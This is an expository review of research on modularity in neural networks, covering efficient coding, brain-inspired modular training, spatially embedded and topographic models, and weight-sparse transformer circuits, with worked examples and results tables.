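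To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to track an agent on a 3 × 3 grid. The networks received each move and had to output the agent's position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others, the fixed rooms, it was always in one of two places. The neurons stayed separated as the share of fixed rooms increased, and became mixed only when all the rooms were fixed.

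The model matches both experiments, but their results were already known. The experiments also differed in other ways, and Whittington and colleagues note that animals ran along stereotyped paths between rewards in the experiment where grid cells warped. A stronger test would vary only the share of sessions with random rewards and check whether a small share is enough to keep the cells separate.

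Correlated variables can also make a separated code look mixed. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron encoded the position of one object. To an experimenter who didn't know about the third object, the neurons encoding its position would seem to respond to the other two. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that some, but not all, reports of mixed selectivity arise this way.

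### Limits of the theory

In this theory, for a fixed strength of encoding, the L2 penalty on the weights favours perpendicular directions for different variables but not separate neurons. The penalty on activity then selects the code that gives each variable its own neurons, but only because activity can't be negative. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that softplus networks separated two tasks by neuron, while tanh networks, whose activity can also be negative, separated them only by direction.

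The proof also requires the encoder to be linear, and the corrected version of Whittington and colleagues' paper gives a counterexample for nonlinear encoders. Two independent variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. In each pair, one neuron is silent whenever the other is active, so none of them needs a bias. This mixed code has an activity cost of 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same readout weights. Splitting e₁ and e₂ into positive and negative parts would also give 2/3, so separate neurons have no advantage in this example. The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore only experimental. But when the inputs in the experiments were nonlinear functions of the variables, Whittington and colleagues found mixed neurons in the early layers and separated ones only in the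 later layers.

Perfect reconstruction is another strong assumption, because it makes a rare point count as much as a common one. In one simulation, Dorrell and colleagues used the four corners of a square as data but gave one corner a probability of only 1%. The code was separated when errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network mixed the variables and reconstructed the rare corner with some error. In an animal or a trained network, corners may therefore have to occur reasonably often to keep a code separated.

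If the activity penalty depends on the absolute size of activity instead of its square, the proof guarantees only that separating variables with independent ranges takes no more activity than mixing them. If the network receives the variables already mixed, along directions that aren't perpendicular, the condition for separation also depends on the weight penalty. *Convex Efficient Coding* shows that this penalty can then cause mixing where the code would otherwise be separated, or the reverse.

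The weight penalty also ignores where the neurons are, so a connection across the whole network is penalised as much as one between neighbours. Dorrell and colleagues list anatomical constraints and sparse connections among the influences their theory does not yet include.

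## What does penalising long connections do to a trained network?

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) gives every neuron a position and penalises long connections more than short ones. *Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced it to make trained networks easier to understand. The idea comes from the connection costs that Clune and colleagues applied to evolving networks, but BIMT uses gradient descent. Ordinary training does not favour placing related neurons near one another, because shuffling a layer's neurons along with their weights changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties, whereas the same shuffle in a brain would lengthen the wiring.

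### The penalty and the swaps

The layers lie one above another, a distance y* apart, and the neurons in each layer are evenly spaced along a line of length A. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus y*. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ (Σ d|w| + y* Σ |b|),

where the first sum runs over all the weights w and the second over the biases b, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. If A is 0, all connections have the same length and the penalty is plain L1. To learn mathematical formulas, Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y* = 0.1, so the longest connections cost about 20 times as much as the shortest for the same weight.

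The strength of the penalty, λ, was 0.001 for the first 5,000 training steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. Starting with a weak penalty presumably lets the network fit the data before it loses many connections, and returning to a weak penalty at the end lets it recover some accuracy.

Gradient descent can change weights but can't move neurons, so every 200 steps the program looks for neurons to swap. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total absolute size of their incoming and outgoing weights and selects the top few (6 for the formulas, 30 for the larger tasks). It tries swapping each of these with every other neuron in the layer and makes the swap that lowers the penalty most, if any swap lowers it. The neurons take their weights with them, so the network still computes the same function.

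Suppose a network copies two inputs, a and b, to two outputs through two hidden neurons. Each layer has a left and a right position, 1 unit apart. In the input and output layers, a is on the left and b is on the right, but the left hidden neuron carries b and the right one carries a. The four connections in use each have a weight of 1 and a length of 1.1, so Σ d|w| is 4.4. Swapping the hidden neurons shortens each connection to 0.1 and reduces the sum to 0.4.

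Gradient descent would have to move the two signals across gradually. If the neurons are linear, it could do this without any error by rotating the hidden layer through an angle θ, and the sum would then be

4 (1.1 cos θ + 0.1 sin θ).

This rises from 4.4 to about 4.42 at 5 degrees before falling to 0.4 at 90 degrees. Even this small rise is enough to stop a method that only accepts decreases. In a nonlinear network, the half-mixed signals would usually also cause errors, making the rise larger.

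### Results on eight small tasks

In the first formula task, the two outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, share no inputs. In the second task, the outputs are x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², so they can share the squares. In the third task, the output is √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), which depends on an intermediate result, the sum under the root.

The other networks had to separate two crescents of points, add numbers modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after division by 59), combine two rearrangements of four objects, or recognise handwritten digits. A small transformer had to work out the slope w in y = wx from one example and apply it to a new x. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

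| Task | Loss or accuracy: no penalty | L1 | BIMT | Q: no penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Formulas with separate inputs | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Formulas with shared squares | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Formula with an intermediate result | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two crescents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
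| Addition modulo 59 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Rearrangements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Slope, transformer | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

BIMT gave the highest Q on every task. It had little or no effect on accuracy in the classification tasks, but raised the loss about sevenfold on the second formula task and elevenfold on the third. These losses are still small, and Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest.

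### How much of the effect is sparsity?

Plain L1 produced roughly 70 to 80% of the increase in Q on the formulas and modular addition, but little or none of it on the crescents, the digits and the transformer task, so distance seems to have mattered more on those three. But these scores are not normalised, and a preference for short connections can raise Q even if a network has no natural divisions. Q ignores where neurons are, so swapping them can affect it only by influencing which connections the penalty removes later. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that further studies need to separate sparsity from modularity.

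*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) compared BIMT with versions that left out parts of it. The networks recognised handwritten digits. An automated search used pairs of digits, such as 3 and 8, to look for the circuit (a small set of neurons) that detects closed loops. The circuit's output scores differed from the whole network's by an average of 1.27 with BIMT, 1.80 with BIMT without swaps, 2.34 with a plain L1 penalty and 8.94 with no penalty.

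For a circuit that detects straight lines, the differences were 1.33, 1.47, 1.38 and 7.12, and the first three are too close to rank. Most of the improvement therefore came from L1. The search was only about 2% faster with BIMT than with no penalty. The swaps made training much slower and used almost 1.5 times as much memory.

### Which modules did researchers test?

Liu and colleagues identified many of their modules by looking at drawings of the networks. For the formulas with separate inputs, the drawing shows two parallel parts, one for each output. In the network for the third formula, one layer had a single active neuron, whose activity closely followed the sum under the root. These are plausible modules, but nobody damaged one to see whether the other still worked.

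The rearrangement network used only nine embedding neurons, which hold its description of each rearrangement. Liu and colleagues note that nine numbers are just enough to write each rearrangement as a 3 × 3 matrix. But when they fitted a linear map from such matrices to the network's nine numbers, in an appendix, the best fit left an error equal to 56% of the squared size of the embeddings. The matching count is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the network represents rearrangements as these matrices.

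They intervened on two tasks. In the crescent network, they removed the remaining weights one at a time, and every removal caused errors. This shows that the network needed each weight, but not that it had separate functions.

The modular-addition network had three branches, and removing one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. This suggests that each branch probably supplies only part of the evidence for the answer. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters in a majority vote, but if each voter were usually right, the remaining two would often be enough to get the right answer. The network has only one task, so the test can't show a double dissociation between tasks.

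A later study provides better evidence of separate functions. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, adapted BIMT to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Their networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, steered an agent around a small grid towards a goal, in some cases past moving obstacles. They replaced the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one:

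λ Σ log(1 + (d − 0.95)|w|).

The L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. With a distance factor of 1, the logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for the two smaller weights together and 1.10 for the single larger one, so it favours a few strong connections.

As the penalty grew, the networks developed a separate module for each axis of movement. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. The agents succeeded less often in the obstacle tasks, but the share of their actions that ended in failure did not increase, which suggests that the remaining modules still worked.

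The separation was weaker in a network with a smaller penalty. Disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%. In the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis, only one module formed.

This division is easy to find in this task because the networks received separate coordinates for each axis and had separate outputs for moving along it. When modules first appeared, the success rate was 11 to 13% lower than without the penalty in the two obstacle tasks and 0.8% lower in a task with two keys and no obstacles. Training also took 17% longer.

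Soligo and colleagues also tried leaving out distance or swaps. Both helped to isolate the modules when penalties were weak, but they made less difference when penalties were strong, probably because extreme sparsity isolates pathways wherever the neurons are. Distance had a clearer effect on function, making the modules in the weights correspond more closely to groups of neurons with correlated activity, especially when the penalty was strong.

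### Functional clusters that are also close together

Recurrent networks trained on many tasks can form groups of neurons that are active in similar tasks, but these groups have no particular location. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) used BIMT to test whether the neurons in each group would also end up close together. They arranged 400 hidden neurons in a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with animals. They used a plain L1 penalty plus an extra penalty on the length of connections between hidden neurons.

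The trained network used only about 100 neurons, most of them near the middle of the grid. Liu and colleagues grouped these neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. To see how compact the groups were, they counted the neurons with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours, and measured how far each group spread. They then compared the results with 10,000 random shuffles of the important neurons' positions. The groups were significantly more compact than in the shuffled versions when the network was trained with BIMT, but not when it was trained with L1 or no penalty.

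The comparison with L1 is not entirely fair, because the L1 penalty does not depend on where neurons are. An L1 network's groups would be scattered across the grid even if their members were densely connected to one another. A fairer test would compare how densely neurons are connected within groups, or rearrange the finished L1 network to shorten its wiring before measuring how compact its groups are. The BIMT result is still informative on its own, because the penalty and the swaps brought together neurons with similar functions while depending only on weights and positions.

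On the grid, BIMT achieved a better balance between accuracy and sparsity than L1. The balance was about the same as with L1 when the neurons were arranged in a line, or when the network was trained on a harder set of 84 tasks. The groups were still compact in both cases. Liu and colleagues didn't remove any groups to see which tasks the network would then do worse on, so the experiment shows that functional groups can also be spatial groups, but not that each group is necessary for particular tasks.

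### Obstacles to larger models

Liu and colleagues describe their original tasks as toy problems and say it is unclear whether BIMT works at larger scale. The user has to choose the space in which the neurons lie, and the swaps take extra computation. The swaps happen one layer at a time, so they can't untangle wiring when doing so would require changing several layers together.

The number of swaps could also become a problem in large layers. A run of 20,000 steps with a round every 200 steps has 100 rounds. If the program considers 30 neurons in each layer per round, it can choose at most 3,000 neurons to move in that layer, and it often chooses the same ones again. A layer with tens of thousands of neurons would need many more rounds or a different way to arrange them.

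Transformers restrict reordering further. Their layers share one set of coordinates, the residual stream, so reordering the coordinates in one layer means reordering them in all layers. Neurons in an attention head, which combines information from different positions in the input, can be swapped only within that head, although whole heads in the same layer can also be swapped. Liu and colleagues removed layer normalisation, which rescales activity at each layer, because it works against sparsity. This worked in their transformer, which had only two layers and one head per layer, but they would like to explore more principled ways to handle normalisation.

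The results also vary from run to run. When Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights of the modular-addition network, its later connections were quite different, although the modules stayed in mostly the same places. The number of modules varied with the random seed but was usually odd. Someone who worked out what the modules do in one trained network might therefore have to work it out again after retraining.

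### Rewarding clusters directly

Another approach penalises connections between clusters regardless of where the neurons are, so it needs no coordinates or swaps. Filan and colleagues had already used such a penalty in small image classifiers, with mixed results. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), Golechha, Cope and Schoots found that pretrained models were hard to divide into clusters and proposed an "enmeshment loss" to discourage interaction between clusters during training.

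Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, developed this into a "clusterability loss" and applied it to image classifiers, small transformers that learned modular addition, and language models. They report that the loss made models more modular and helped them learn different, disjoint and smaller circuits. The finding about circuits is more informative because it concerns the models' computations, whereas more modular weights are expected from a loss that directly rewards them.

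## Do networks laid out in space develop specialised regions?

The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, to places or to language. Damage to one of these regions can impair one ability and spare others, which is some of the strongest evidence that they are modules. Artificial networks whose units are assigned positions in space can develop similar-looking regions, as networks laid out on a grid did under brain-inspired modular training. But researchers have mostly compared the artificial regions with maps of the brain instead of damaging them to see which abilities are impaired.

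### Recurrent networks in a box

In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) gave every unit of a recurrent network a position in three-dimensional space. Their institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, says the work was motivated by a trade-off between limiting the resources that connections use and processing information well.

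A follow-up study by Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, describes the method in detail. The 100 units sit in a box of 5 × 5 × 4, and training minimises

task loss + γ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ.

The sum runs over all pairs of units. The weight of the connection is w, the distance between the two units is d, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The last factor, c, is communicability, which measures how easily signals pass between two units by all routes, not only the direct one. To calculate it, the program divides each weight by the square root of the product of the two units' total connection weights. This gives a matrix A, and the communicabilities are the entries of

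C = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The entries of A² add up the routes with two steps, those of A³ the routes with three, and so on. Communicability gives longer routes less weight. In a chain of three units with equal positive weights, neighbours have a communicability of about 0.83. The two ends have a communicability of 0.27, even though they are not directly connected.

The penalty is therefore largest for a connection that is strong, long and between units that already communicate easily. Without the factor c, the penalty would be much like the one in brain-inspired modular training, except that the units here never swap places. Without either d or c, it is a plain L1 penalty, which served as the control.

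The task was a simple inference. The network saw a goal in one of the four corners of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps and had to remember it for another 10. It then saw two options for 20 steps and had to choose the one closer to the goal. Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with each penalty, gradually increasing γ, and presented those that reached more than 90% accuracy.

Achterberg and colleagues found that spatially embedded networks became more modular than networks trained with L1 regularisation. The spatially embedded networks also developed small-world wiring, in which most connections are local but any unit can reach any other in a few steps. Units with similar functions were close together, but they also showed mixed selectivity, meaning that single units responded to more than one task variable. Because these features appeared in the same networks, modular wiring does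 not imply that each neuron has only one function.

This doesn't contradict Dorrell and colleagues' theory, in which a penalty on activity can give each variable its own neurons, because the spatial penalty applies to weights, not activity.

As with brain-inspired modular training, distance alone could explain much of the higher Q. If every unit in the box were connected only to its immediate neighbours, with equal weights, dividing the box into eight blocks would give a Q of about 0.59. Comparing against L1 networks doesn't control for this. Randomised networks with the same relation between weight and distance would be a better comparison.

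### Many ways to be modular

L1 networks also became more modular during training, so Sheeran and colleagues looked for differences between the two kinds of modularity. They scaled each network's weights to sum to 1 and calculated their Shannon entropy, which is high when many connections share the weight evenly and low when a few hold most of it. For example, 100 equal weights have an entropy of 6.6 bits, while 10 have 3.3 bits.

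More modular spatially embedded networks had lower entropy, but modular L1 networks had high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that many arrangements of weights can be modular, and that spatial embedding confines training to a small subset of them. Networks penalised for distance but not communicability had the lowest entropy, which suggests that distance is the main cause of the low entropy.

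In the example network, stronger connections tended to be shorter. The correlation between weight and length was −0.43 halfway through training, when length accounted for about 18% of the variation in weight, and −0.28 near the end, when it accounted for about 8%. Distance limits the wiring, but much of it still depends on the task.

For each penalty, the follow-up also included 100 networks of spiking units, which send brief pulses as real neurons do. These networks had to recognise spoken digits in English and German. The differences in modularity and entropy were similar, although these networks only had to exceed 45% accuracy (guessing would give 5%).

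Spatial embedding also changed the networks' dynamics. The distance between two units is the same in both directions, so the two connections between them became more alike. In a linear network, fully symmetric connections prevent activity from oscillating. Sheeran and colleagues suggest that spatial constraints also allow activity to change over a wider range of timescales. But they did not remove any modules, so these measurements don't show whether the modules had separate functions.

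*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* provides stronger evidence that layout matters to activity. Its recurrent networks had units placed at the positions of real brain regions. Only spatially embedded networks predicted activity in human brain scans, and only when the regions were in their true places. This, too, tests for resemblance to the brain rather than for separate functions. Most work on such penalties also uses very small networks. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) varies network size, but only from 50 to 200 units.

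### Rewarding neighbours for responding alike

Models of the visual system usually have a different kind of spatial loss. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, placed the units of each layer of an image network on a simulated sheet of cortex and rewarded nearby units for similar responses. For each layer, they added the loss

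1 − corr(r, D), with Dᵢ = 1/(dᵢ + 1).

Here r lists how strongly the responses of each pair of units correlate across a batch of images, d lists the distance between the units in each pair, and corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The loss doesn't include the weights, and it is lowest when the pairs with the most similar responses are also the closest together.

The network's main task was to recognise two altered versions of the same photograph as belonging together, which requires no labels. Before training, Margalit and colleagues took a network without the spatial loss and swapped its units' positions until neighbours responded alike to striped patterns. They then fixed the positions, reset the weights and trained the network with both losses.

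An early layer developed a map like the one in the primary visual cortex of macaques. The edge orientation that units preferred changed gradually across the sheet, and in some places all orientations met around a point, a pattern called a pinwheel. The smoothness score ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 across five networks, compared with 0.68 in the macaque and at most 0.39 without the spatial loss. The networks had 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per unit of area, fewer than the macaque's 3.1.

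A later layer developed patches of units that responded most strongly to faces, bodies, written characters or places. The number and size of these patches did not differ significantly from those of patches in the human ventral temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. Networks without the spatial loss had no such patches. However, the model also had object patches and a large central place patch between face patches, neither of which appears in the human data.

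The spatial loss reduced accuracy at naming objects from 48.5% to 43.9%. It improved predictions of brain activity when each location in the brain scan had to match a single unit, but not when each prediction could combine many units. The loss therefore seems to have changed how information was distributed across units more than what information the network had.

The patches also depended on what the network learned. Networks trained with the same spatial loss, but using labels to learn to name objects, developed no patches. Training on noise or simple patterns produced maps like those in the early visual cortex, but not a realistic arrangement in the later layer.

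These models still lack some features of the brain's layout. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) found a gradual map in the human lateral visual cortex that reflects how closely body parts and objects relate to action. Cortinovis's doctoral thesis reports that topographic models reproduce parts of the ventral layout but consistently fail to account for this action-based map.

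### Penalising wires or changing the filters

A spatial loss on units' responses can indirectly reduce the wiring a network needs. Margalit and colleagues estimated the length of fibre needed to connect active groups of units in neighbouring layers. A stronger spatial loss reduced this length but also reduced accuracy.

Nicholas Blauch and colleagues' Interactive Topographic Network (2022) takes a more direct approach, with a penalty on wiring instead of a reward for similar neighbours. Its regions are highly specialised but not fully modular. In Margalit and colleagues' comparison, a version of this network had patches about as large as those in the human brain, but more than twice as many.

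Convolutional networks are an awkward model of cortex, because training can't change a filter in one place without changing it everywhere. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation and human visual behaviour*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) let every unit learn its own weights and added a loss that encourages neighbouring units to have similar weights. They trained the networks to sort photographs into 565 categories.

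| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Convolutional, with shared filters | 43.2% |
| Separate weights, no smoothness loss | 36.9% |
| Separate weights, weak smoothness loss | 34.5% |
| Separate weights, medium smoothness loss | 36.0% |
| Separate weights, strong smoothness loss | 35.8% |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from giving up shared filters. The smoothness loss lowered accuracy by at most another 2.4 percentage points. It produced smooth orientation maps in the first layer and clusters of units that responded most strongly to faces, tools or places in the last. Without it, units with different responses were scattered at random, so the task alone did not create the layout.

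Units near the centre of the sheet developed more varied preferences than those at the edge. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images towards the bottom right, the varied region moved with them. The spatial loss encouraged neighbouring units to be similar, but the training images determined where preferences varied most.

### Language models on a grid

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) applied the spatial loss, which rewards nearby units for similar responses, to a small transformer that predicts the next word. The 784 output units of each attention and feed-forward block were arranged on a 28 × 28 grid. Each layer had its own random arrangement, because otherwise the model reduced the loss by passing the same pattern from layer to layer.

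The model developed clusters that responded more to sentences than to strings of invented words, and others that responded more to verbs than to nouns, or the reverse. Rathi and colleagues measured this clustering with Moran's I, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when neighbours have similar values. For the difference between responses to verbs and nouns, it was 0.48 with the spatial loss and 0.11 without it.

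Human brain scans had a clustering score of 0.96, but each point in a scan averages over many neurons. When Rathi and colleagues imitated this averaging by blurring the models' activity, the scores rose to 0.81 with the spatial loss and 0.60 without it. Because blurring can make even a model without the spatial loss look fairly clustered, the scores for individual units are better evidence that the loss has an effect.

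| Measure | With spatial loss | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction loss on new text | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| BLiMP, a test of grammar | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE, language tasks after fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain-Score, similarity to brain activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Rathi and colleagues describe the drop in performance as almost zero. But the difference in prediction loss means the typical probability of the correct next token was about 10% lower, a modest but not negligible difference. They suggest the spatial loss might have raised the GLUE score by reducing overfitting.

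*Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model that uses local connections within attention instead of a smoothness loss. A large version based on the BERT architecture developed spatial organisation in every layer without a significant loss of performance. When Rathi and colleagues tested this model on verbs and nouns, its clustering score (Moran's I) was 0.66, higher than their own model's. Yet only about 11% of its units responded significantly differently to verbs and nouns. The model had a smooth map of mostly weak preferences, so a high clustering score doesn't require specialised units. Topoformer also had less training data than Rathi and colleagues' model and only one attention head per layer, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two spatial constraints.

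### When is a patch a module?

A smooth map places units with similar responses close together. A region of the map is a module only if it has few connections to the rest of the network and if damage to it impairs its function while sparing other functions. The spatial losses in the vision and language models do not require either property.

They may even favour gradual change over clear boundaries. Suppose four units in a row carry two independent quantities, a and b, with equal variance. The table gives Rathi and colleagues' spatial loss, ½(1 − corr), for three arrangements, using the inverse of the distance between units.

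| Activity of the four units | Spatial loss |
|---|---:|
| Gradual: a, 0.87a + 0.5b, 0.5a + 0.87b, b | 0.03 |
| Two blocks: a, a, b, b | 0.15 |
| Alternating: a, b, a, b | 0.78 |

The gradual map scores better than the two blocks because the blocks have a sharp border, where two neighbours have unrelated activity. Both score much better than the alternating arrangement. So in this small example, the loss brings similar units together but doesn't favour separate groups.

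The two layouts respond differently to damage. Suppose the next layer recovers a and b using the smallest weights that work, and an experimenter silences the first unit. With two blocks, the network loses half of a and keeps all of b. With the gradual map, it loses about 62% of a, and its estimate of b is off by 0.27a. The first unit in the gradual map carried only a, so it would have looked like part of a specialised patch, but silencing it still affects both quantities.

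Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, make a similar argument about the brain. They fitted a smooth map to the representations of a deep image network. The map had regions that preferred faces or scenes, although nobody had specified separate modules for either. They propose that the visual cortex could likewise be a smooth map of a single object space. Their result shows that category patches are possible without separate modules, but the patches in real brains may still have separate functions. Selective deficits after brain damage are evidence that some of them do.

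The connections also differ from those of structural modules. In Margalit and colleagues' network, units in the same layer aren't connected to one another, so a patch can't have dense internal connections. In Rathi and colleagues' model, layers keep their full connectivity, and every unit's output enters the residual stream, which feeds all later layers. The losses would be just as low if every patch sent its output everywhere.

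The experiment with spiking and non-spiking networks measured connections but not the effects of damage. Lu and colleagues tested damage by removing 25% of the units, either where neighbours had similar orientation preferences or where their preferences varied. With a medium smoothness loss, accuracy fell from 36% to 29% after damage to the uniform regions and to 10% after damage to the varied ones. The uniform regions were more redundant, as expected if neighbouring units do much the same work. But in this test they reported only overall accuracy, which can't show whether a region served one function and not another.

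Margalit and colleagues propose using their model to predict how disturbing a small group of neurons would affect behaviour, and they demonstrated this by simulating electrical stimulation. An experimenter could test whether the patches are modules by silencing the face and place patches in turn and looking for a double dissociation between recognising faces and recognising places. The same test could compare verb and noun clusters in a language model. Counting the connections that cross each patch's border would show whether the network is also modular in structure.

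## Do sparse weights or expert routing make transformers modular?

Transformers can be sparse in two different ways. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero whatever the input, so each neuron has only a few connections. In a mixture of experts, nearly all the weights are non-zero, but a learned router sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Weight sparsity resembles the limits on connections that made some evolved networks modular. Experts are separate parts by design, but they are functional modules only if different functions depend on different experts.

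### Training with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This method fixes the number of connections exactly, whereas an L1 penalty only encourages small weights.

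The earlier example of two neurons that carry the quantities a and b shows why sparse weights might keep functions separate. The pair needs four non-zero incoming weights if each neuron mixes a and b, but only two if one carries a and the other carries b. A network with a fixed number of non-zero weights can then use the other two elsewhere.

To find out which parts of a model perform a task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tests, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask like the one Csordás and colleagues used, but over nodes instead of weights. The nodes were individual neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Deleting a node meant fixing its activity at its average over the training data. The mask minimised

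task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. The nodes that remain are the circuit for that task. Gao and colleagues usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model badly impaired its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

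Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and zeros scattered through a matrix make this inefficient. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

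### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In one sparse model, the circuit for predicting the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for both kinds of mark and so detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

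A later attention head carries this information to the end of the string. The last token has a query q, each token j up to that point has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and the head outputs

Σ vⱼ exp(q kⱼ) / Σ exp(q kⱼ).

The first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value, while the query is a positive constant. Suppose q kⱼ is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or about 0.88, of the head's attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88. The sign determines which mark the model uses.

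This circuit is small, but it is connected to the rest of the model. The two neurons and the attention channels they feed have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Another circuit, which decides how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list, has six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also found that only some nodes in the quotation circuit have a single meaning across all the training data. In more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also perform other tasks, though much less so than in dense models.

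### Are small circuits also separate?

Small circuits should overlap less than large ones even if training does nothing to separate tasks. Two random sets of k nodes from a network of N nodes share about k²/N nodes. With 10,000 nodes, two circuits of 160 nodes would share two or three by chance, and two circuits of 10 nodes would almost never share any. But real tasks don't use random nodes, and every task that involves strings, for example, could rely on the same quotation detector. Showing that circuits are separate therefore requires testing for a double dissociation between tasks, not just measuring circuit size.

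Sheng and Fu (2026) ran a one-sided version of this test in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. Their transformers had about 416 million parameters and learned to choose the next step in short logical proofs, some of which needed one rule while others combined several. In a sparse model, they removed the components that were in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its single rules. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell, while accuracy on the single rules was largely unaffected.

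This is a single dissociation, so it may partly reflect the greater difficulty of the combined tasks. The reverse result would be surprising, because a combined proof presumably needs the parts of the model that apply its single rules. Two unrelated tasks would be a better test.

Any measure of overlap also depends on how researchers extract and compare circuits. Sheng and Fu compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. Overlap was high when they compared the ten top-ranked attention heads and always broke ties the same way, but it fell sharply when they broke ties at random. When they compared groups of connections, overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

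Pruning may find circuits that the model doesn't use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated earlier work on three language tasks and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then tested pruning on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else. In some circuits for real tasks, nodes also had a different role after pruning than in the full model.

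The replication fixed the activity of deleted nodes at zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed it at each node's average. The replication's author suspects that using averages gives more faithful circuits, but those circuits would be larger, at about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The criticism applies to pruning and doesn't show that sparse training fails to organise the model.

At least one of Gao and colleagues' circuits predicted how the full model behaves. The bracket circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer, and the full model did fail on long nested lists.

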